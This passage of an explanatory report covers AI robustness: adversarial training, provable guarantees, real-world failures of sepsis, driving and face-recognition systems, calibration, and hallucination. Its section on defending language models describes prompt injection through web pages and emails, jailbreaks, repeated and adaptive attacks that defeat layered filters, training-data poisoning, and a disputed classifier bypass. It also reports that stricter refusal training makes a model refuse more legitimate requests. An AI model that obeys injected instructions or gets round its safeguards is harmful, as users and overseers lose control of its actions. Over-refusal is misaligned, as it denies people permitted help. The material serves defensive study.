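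This loss of accuracy has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56 per cent on unaltered pictures, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35 per cent. Training recipes may cause some of the remaining loss. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised the weight that training gives to robustness from 2 to 6. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent, and accuracy under attack also fell, from 71.22 to 70.69 per cent. If the two goals strictly competed at this level, the network should have become more robust as it lost accuracy. The result fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that the classes in such collections lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust.

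### Are larger models closing the gap?

Researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to compare robust classifiers. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still gets right when AutoAttack can alter them. Bunzel's figures, from July 2026, show the leading model on each collection alongside the best ordinary model.

| Collection | Largest change per value | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model on unaltered pictures |
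|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. In 2025, Wu and colleagues came close to the leaders' robustness with better accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, their largest network reached 74.97 per cent accuracy under attack and 95.76 per cent on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was less than a point below the leader's under attack and seven points higher on unaltered pictures.

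Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether scale would make models robust. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted formulas to predict robustness from these three factors. Their best network set a record of 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, about three points above the previous one. But the fitted curve rises slowly and levels off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. That estimate extends the curve by a factor of about a billion beyond anything they ran, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the computation would be impractical even if the estimate were much too high.

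Progress since then appears to have been slow. The leading CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's table has the same architecture as the 2024 record holder, with an extra step applied after training, so the gain of 1.6 points did not come from a bigger network. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, gained 3.7 points over a network that scored 71.31 per cent by moving to a larger design and training it five times as long.

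The plateau near 90 per cent is partly a product of the test, which counts an answer as wrong even when the attack has changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best model got wrong. They judged that the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of them. In 39 per cent of those 727, the picture now looked like something else, and most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. When the researchers removed all 727 from the test, the model's score rose to 79.49 per cent.

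They used the same exercise to estimate human accuracy on the attacked pictures at 90.46 per cent. The estimate is rough because the three judges were members of the research team and the calculation assumes that people would correctly classify every picture the model did. The attacks were also aimed at the network, not at people.

ImageNet has no comparable human figure, but a recent experiment compared robust ImageNet models with people in another way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time, partly because whenever one classifier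 in a pair agreed with a person, the other had to disagree. The more telling result is that 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Training a network to ignore small changes evidently does not teach it to categorize images as people do.

### A guarantee, and how little it covers

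Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit, because a better attack may later find damaging changes to pictures where AutoAttack found none. Other methods prove that no change within a certain distance can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing is the best known, and RobustBench cites the version by Cohen and colleagues (2019) as an example of a provable guarantee.

The method works with any trained classifier. To classify a picture, a program adds random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and records the classifier's answer. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The returned answer then stays the same for every change to the picture shorter than

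`R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))`

Φ⁻¹ and the length of a change are defined as in the theorems on geometry. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearly identical pictures have nearly the same distribution, so the classifier's votes on them cannot differ much. In the worst case, a change of length r lowers the leader's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two probabilities become equal when r reaches R.

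Suppose that σ is 0.5, half the full range from black to white, and that the classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "dog" and the other 10 per cent "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Changing each of the 150,528 values in the 224 by 224 photograph by one step of 1/255 produces a change of length √150,528 / 255, or 1.52, more than twice the guaranteed radius. The guarantee covers a one-step change to at most about 26,700 of the values, or 18 per cent.

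To cover the whole photograph at the same σ, the classifier would have to answer "dog" on about 99.9 per cent of the noisy copies. Engineers could instead keep the 90 per cent and raise σ to about 1.19. But noise of that size exceeds the whole range from black to white, and if the classifier can no longer recognise the noisy copies, it will not reach 90 per cent. A larger radius therefore tends to reduce accuracy.

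The proof covers only changes within the radius, so a larger change may or may not fool the classifier. It shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. It also depends on estimates of p_A and p_B from a limited number of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of error, and each answer requires running the classifier thousands of times. Proofs about general-purpose systems are further from being achieved. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, concludes that nobody can yet scale such proofs to large models, and that they assume test conditions match real use.

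### Defending language models

Besides prompt injection, language models face jailbreaks, in which the user gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. Developers respond to both with adversarial training, in which they collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse or ignore them.

Adversarial training is harder for text than for images. For a photograph, researchers can write down S, the set of allowed changes in the training formula, and search it. For text, an attack may use any wording, in any language, over any number of messages, so there is no agreed S to search. Developers can train only against known attacks and others that resemble them. The International AI Safety Report calls this a "cat and mouse" game, in which developers fix weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. One public competition collected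 more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Some researchers also found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, a distribution shift that arises without anyone designing it.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, so that the developer's rules outrank the user's request, and text in a web page or an email carries no authority. This training addresses the lack of a barrier between instructions and data by teaching the model a habit, without creating the barrier itself.

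Other defences work outside the model. An input classifier is a separate program that screens each request before the model answers, and an output classifier screens the answer before the user sees it. Developers can update either without retraining the main model. But stricter classifiers block more legitimate requests, much as image classifiers lose accuracy when they are made more robust. Training a model to refuse more has the same drawback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests far more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

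The most dependable protection is to restrict what the system can do. If an email assistant can send a message only after its user approves the text, a planted instruction that fools the model still cannot make it forward the inbox. This method, called sandboxing, limits the damage but does not make the model harder to fool. The International AI Safety Report notes that it does not suit every application, because some systems have to act directly in the world to be useful.

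Developers combine these measures in layers. Three layers that each missed one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated. But an attacker who knows the layers can look for an input that gets past all of them, so the failures are related. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim companion to the International AI Safety Report, warn that sophisticated attacks can defeat several layers when designed for each one.

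In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of prompt injection had been falling slightly, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Laboratories have since published more detailed figures in system cards, their reports on tests of new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

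If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. The measured rate stayed well below that, so the attacks failed in some situations however often the attackers tried. Still, the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of safety when an attacker can retry freely.

Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario, against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, The Decoder reports, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5. No attack on Opus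 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These tests differ from the ones behind the 2025 figure, so the results don't show a single fall from half to 2 per cent. Within the Gray Swan test, however, the improvement between Opus models is large and looks more like a shrinking shortfall than a fixed limit. Still, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

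Making models larger may not protect them against attacks on their training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which adding as few as 250 malicious documents to that data let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour with a particular prompt. Some of this work found that the number of documents needed hardly depends on the model's size.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

Every robustness test replaces the maximum in the formula with the worst case the testers found, so a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. In results listed by Reznik and colleagues, a robust ImageNet network, a ResNet-101, classified 46.5 per cent of pictures correctly under a 100-round attack of the kind engineers use in training. The same network classified only 42.2 per cent correctly under AutoAttack, with the same limit on changes to the pictures.

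Defences can widen this gap unintentionally. Many attacks on image classifiers use the network's error signal to find images it will misclassify, and some defences only make that signal uninformative. The attack then fails, even though images that fool the network still exist, as close to the original as before. RobustBench excludes types of model that are prone to this problem, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which testers design to defeat a particular defence. Without these attacks, researchers might tune new defences to AutoAttack, the standard test, until it no longer measured robustness.

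Similarly, testing a language model's filter and finding that it blocks 99 per cent of last year's attacks shows only that it recognises those attacks. Real attackers adjust when an input fails, and over time they can learn a lot about a secret defence. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key, and the same assumption makes sense here. Nasr and colleagues (2025) re-tested published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each, and most performed far worse than in their original evaluations.

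Testers also have to agree beforehand on what counts as failure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that restrict the model's use in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have bypassed these safeguards, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute unless the developer has published a definition of failure.

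A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If the 129 browser scenarios in the Opus 5 test were a random sample of all possible attacks, a result of no successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. But attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Once one attacker finds a page that works, others can copy it and use it against everyone who runs the same model.

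## What do fragile systems do to safety and equal treatment?

A fragile model can hurt people even when no one attacks it. This can happen when an organisation uses the model where errors matter, such as in a hospital ward or a police station. If the model makes an error, and someone relies on the output without catching the error or a machine acts on it directly, the result can be late treatment, a collision or an arrest. A mistaken face match matters little in a personal photo album, but in a police investigation it can put the wrong person in jail.

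Many safeguards assume that a person will catch the system's mistakes. Jensen and colleagues cite social science findings that operators often trust automated systems too much, even those designed only to assist. They add that recent advances in machine learning have often made it harder for a supervisor to foresee which changes will disrupt a system.

One way to decide whether fragility caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the model had been robust, meaning that it worked as well in that setting as it did where its developers built and tested it. If not, fragility was a cause, though perhaps not the only one. This test also distinguishes fragile models from those that always performed poorly, because a model that is equally poor everywhere is robust in this sense.

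### A hospital alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

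Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent, and raised alerts on 6,971 stays, of which only about 12 per cent involved sepsis. In only 183 cases, it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

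Much of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model came from how Epic had defined sepsis, not from using the model in a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, study co-author Karandeep Singh says that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained on such data can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and this one even used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. A perfectly robust version of the model would still have mostly flagged cases that doctors already suspected, so robustness would not have prevented this part of the failure.

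Fragility probably explains another part. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version, which used the same fixed weights at every hospital, had AUCs in outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in very sick patients, in which case some of that drop would affect any model.

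The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, lets each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It had a higher AUC than the first version at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. For each site, the researchers also found the score threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

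| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital in the same position as Michigan that borrowed Emory's cut-off of 37 would catch well under 60 per cent of its cases. All four sites had retrained the model, so the study does not measure how it performs without retraining. Retraining helps by removing the difference between the training data and the patients, so it does not show that the model can cope with such differences. The model also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

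The four-site study found no sign that the model performed disproportionately badly for any race, sex or age group. The researchers recorded deaths but did not design the study to show whether the model affected them, so the harm from missed cases is inferred from the effects of late treatment. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

### A good safety record and a freeway ban

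On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101. The company has also stopped freeway rides in its other cities.

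Waymo already knew about the problem. Seven of its cars had driven between the cones into closed lanes on 18 May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and Waymo then recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet. In its recall filing, the company said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July, but within four months its cars were entering construction zones again.

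The first of those causes is a robustness failure, and a car that recognised unfamiliar road layouts as reliably as ordinary ones would have stayed out. The second may not be, because a car could detect every cone and still drive past them if its engineers had ranked the risks badly. Either way, passengers could not easily correct the mistake. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In the November traffic stop, officers had to block the taxi with their own vehicles.

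Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers.

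This record is compatible with the ban because the two concern different roads and different events. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets and excludes freeways. The analysis also counts only crashes, so it doesn't include a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone. Federal records listed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, even though Waymo had paused freeway service there because of problems with construction zones.

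Even if Waymo's cars had injured people when they entered closed work zones, the company's average reduction in injury crashes would hardly have changed. Its figures imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for its cars, a reduction of 82 per cent. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the June recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. If there had been 15, and each had injured someone and been added to Waymo's count, the reduction would have been about 80.5 per cent.

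Waymo did the analysis itself and chose how to estimate what human drivers would have done. It raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police, a 32 per cent correction according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. Waymo could not match human driving to its own by time of day, and its cities get almost no snow. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

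The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes in a smaller, independent study comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), while in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people on a small sample. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, so it supports Waymo's general conclusion but does not verify the 82 per cent figure.

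### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Police use face recognition in two ways. A live system compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. A retrospective search compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. If the suspect is not in the database, the closest match is an innocent person. Blurred or badly lit pictures make false matches more likely because they contain less detail to tell similar faces apart.

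Facial recognition software produces more false matches for people of colour, women, and older and young people, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal campaign group cited in Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). Small differences in error rates matter when a search covers millions of faces. Suppose a system wrongly matches one face in a million from one group and five in a million from another. A search of a million faces from each group would flag, on average, one innocent person in the first and five in the second, although the system is more than 99.999 per cent accurate for both.

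A face recognition system can also have a low error rate per face but a much higher one per alert. According to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a live trial and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. That is 0.0009 per cent of the faces but nearly 4 per cent of the alerts, and an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure. These figures do not show that anyone was wrongly arrested.

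By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people arrested in the United States since 2019 because of bad facial recognition matches, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The number is a minimum because it includes only cases that have come to light, and it is too small and selective to show how wrongful arrests divide between groups. Others have since gone to court, including a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail. She sued in September over a match that, she alleges, North Dakota police treated as sufficient grounds for arrest, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

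One of the 15 is Jalil Richardson. Investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, had car-park footage of a man selling a stolen car, and the system they ran it through returned Richardson as an 85 per cent match. That figure is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards placed him at work during the sale. He was still held for 86 days, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

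The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided the case. But the only other step Reason identified in the investigation was a photo line-up, which is weak confirmation after a false match. The search picks people who look like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit's face is likely to pick the same person. A Maryland detective made a similar mistake in the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom police accused of bank fraud in a state she had never visited. The detective claimed to have confirmed the match by comparing two photographs.

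A system that worked as well on surveillance footage as on clear portraits would probably have spared some of these people, as would officers who checked alibis before seeking warrants. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said that a face match alone does not justify an arrest. Both the software and the people who used it are therefore to blame. Where the software's error rate is higher for one group, careless police work will also harm that group more often, even if officers treat every match alike.

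### A model that worked as designed and was still unfair

A model can treat people unequally without being fragile. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

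The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted next year's medical costs well. Its makers used those costs as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the middle score, actual costs were nearly the same for Black patients ($5,147) and White patients ($4,995). But an average of $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were.

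By the test for blame, robustness would have made no difference. A perfectly robust version would have predicted costs accurately at every hospital and had the same bias wherever Black patients received less care. The program needed to predict something other than cost. If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of selection, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

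The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a fix that kept the same data and training process but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Doctors, who made the final choice for many patients, had corrected very little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

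### Is average safety what matters?

If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, the freeway ban adds risk to each trip that moves back to a human driver, and a regulator that reacts to alarming videos could cause more injuries than it prevents. This argument is strong on city streets, where both Waymo's figures and the insurers' study favour the cars, but weaker on freeways, which the published comparison does not cover. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that, before the service began there, Waymo's own staff said freeways present different unusual situations and more severe collisions than city streets.

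An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. Consider 1,000 cars that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in nine million. If the cars instead share a fault triggered by an event that happens one day in 1,000, such as a flood, all 1,000 fail at once. The average is still one failure per day, but a city with enough ambulances for one crash may not have enough for hundreds.

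Waymo's record contains failures of the second kind, though on a much smaller scale. Three cars entered the same closure in November, and seven entered closed lanes on one day in May. CBS News also lists robotaxis that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and shut down during a San Francisco power cut. Human drivers make mistakes too, but one driver's drowsiness does not spread to other drivers. The first sepsis model also had the same fixed weights at hundreds of hospitals, so a blind spot in it would have affected patients at all of them. When face recognition makes more false matches for one group, people in that group keep bearing its errors even if its average accuracy is good.

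Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, since one update can correct every car. But the update that put Waymo back on freeways in July did not stop its cars from entering construction zones. An average includes rare disasters only after enough miles for them to occur, and Waymo has not yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. California's order leaves the cars on city streets, where the evidence in their favour is good, and keeps them off freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the fault.

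## Do AI models know when they are likely to be wrong?

The software that matched Jalil Richardson's face gave the police a similarity score, but they needed to know how likely the match was to be right. Most models produce a number that looks like a confidence score, but its reliability depends on how well it is calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and, for each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

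`ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |`

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in group b, acc(b) the share of that group that is right and conf(b) its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.20 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the error is 0.10.

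Confidence figures can have a low calibration error without being useful. The model in this example got 130 of its 200 answers right. If it had reported 65 per cent confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the figure to decide which answers to check. To help with that, confidence needs to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 if the model always reports 65 per cent, and only 0.55 for the model's actual confidence figures.

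The calibration error can also be low because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a group. Suppose a model reports 80 per cent confidence on every question, and gets all of its arithmetic questions right but only 60 per cent of an equal number of history questions. Its calibration error is zero, but someone who asks it only about history will get wrong answers twice as often as its reported confidence implies.

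### Repairing an overconfident classifier

An image classifier scores each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that as networks made fewer mistakes, these probabilities matched their success rate less well. Network size and training methods both strongly affected the match, though the researchers left open why. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that Guo and colleagues found the mismatch tended to be worse in larger networks and had been absent from networks a decade earlier.

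The loss function probably explains part of this overconfidence. A network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower its average loss by raising its confidence in those labels. Nothing in that process ties the confidence to the network's lower success rate on new pictures.

Guo and colleagues tested several repairs and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it, engineers divide every raw score z by one positive number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

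`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. If two labels have scores of 2.2 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 90 per cent at T = 1 and 75 per cent at T = 2. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which is highest, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the T that makes the right answers most probable on data they kept out of training.

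In the example with 200 answers, if each question has two possible answers, the best temperature is about 2.4. It lowers the 90 per cent answers to 71 per cent and the 60 per cent answers to 54 per cent, and the calibration error drops from 0.10 to about 0.035. The error can't reach zero because the same temperature applies to both groups, and only one of them was overconfident. The AUC is still 0.55, so the adjusted confidence scores are closer to the actual accuracy on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

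A classifier's average miscalibration is therefore easy to correct on data like those used to choose the temperature T. The correction may fail under distribution shift, so a temperature that a hospital fits on its own X-rays may not suit another hospital's.

### Why language models invent facts

Language models often start out well calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but not after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to argue that ordinary training on text produces calibrated models, and that such models must produce falsehoods.

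The researchers first asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, and all were wrong.

The argument comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). A base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, produces each kind of statement about as often as its training text does. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in any new text from the same source concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. If the model matches the source, about 20 per cent of its birthday statements must also concern such people. It has no information about these dates, so it gets about one in 365 right, and nearly all of that 20 per cent is false.

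*Innovation* (2026) sets out the conditions of the theorem. Given the training data, every statement missing from them must be equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows the probabilities to differ by a fixed factor. True statements must also be rare among the plausible ones. A calibrated model then hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to the "missing mass", the probability that a new statement from the source is not in the training data.

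Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the share of observations that occur exactly once. A birthday statement removed from the training text is new to the remaining text only if it occurred once. The share of statements that occur once is therefore the share that would have been new had they come last, and it approximates the probability that the next statement from the source will be new.

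Kalai and colleagues put this into a bound for questions whose answers follow no pattern. If s is the share of training examples that occur once and N is the number of examples, then for birthdays the rate of false answers is, with 99 per cent probability, at least

`s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ`

The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With 100 million examples, 20 per cent of which occur once, the bound is 18 per cent minus δ. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above s, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under these conditions.

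### Writing is harder than judging

The 2025 paper also proves a more general result, which covers errors of every kind by comparing writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are falsehoods drawn evenly from a stock of plausible ones. Any language model can serve as a judge. Testers count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods in the stock, and as "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

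`rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ`

Here |V| is the number of true statements. The miscalibration δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often the training text does.

The proof measures the model's false output above and below the cut-off. Half the test items are false, so twice the error rate equals the share of falsehoods that fall above the cut-off plus the share of true items that fall below it. Each falsehood above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model produces these falsehoods at a rate at least equal to their share of all falsehoods. Statements below the cut-off make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text, to within δ. True statements below the cut-off each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's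 output. The rest of its output below the cut-off is false. Adding the two amounts of false output gives the bound.

For birthdays, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a per cent. A model that would misjudge 10 per cent of the test items must then produce falsehoods at least 19 per cent of the time, minus δ. Training keeps δ small because, if a model gave too much or too little probability to the responses above the cut-off as a group, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce its loss.

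Because the result covers every kind of error, it also separates causes that call for different remedies. Some errors come from missing facts, and others from a model that is poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is only one. Language models receive text in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat errors in their training text, and they cannot answer some questions, however capable they are, such as what a well-encrypted message says.

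### What declining to answer changes

The bounds apply to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models inevitably hallucinate. As a counterexample, they describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it responds "I don't know" to anything they don't cover.

The theorem doesn't apply to the database system because the system is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, which concerns how often a model produces each kind of text. The system produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary writing. This does no harm, since people who ask for a birthday don't need replies to match the frequencies of ordinary writing. A model can decline to answer and still be calibrated in the everyday sense. If it gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance, its confidence is exactly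 right, and it has produced no false statement. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread because it uses "calibrated" only in the theorem's sense.

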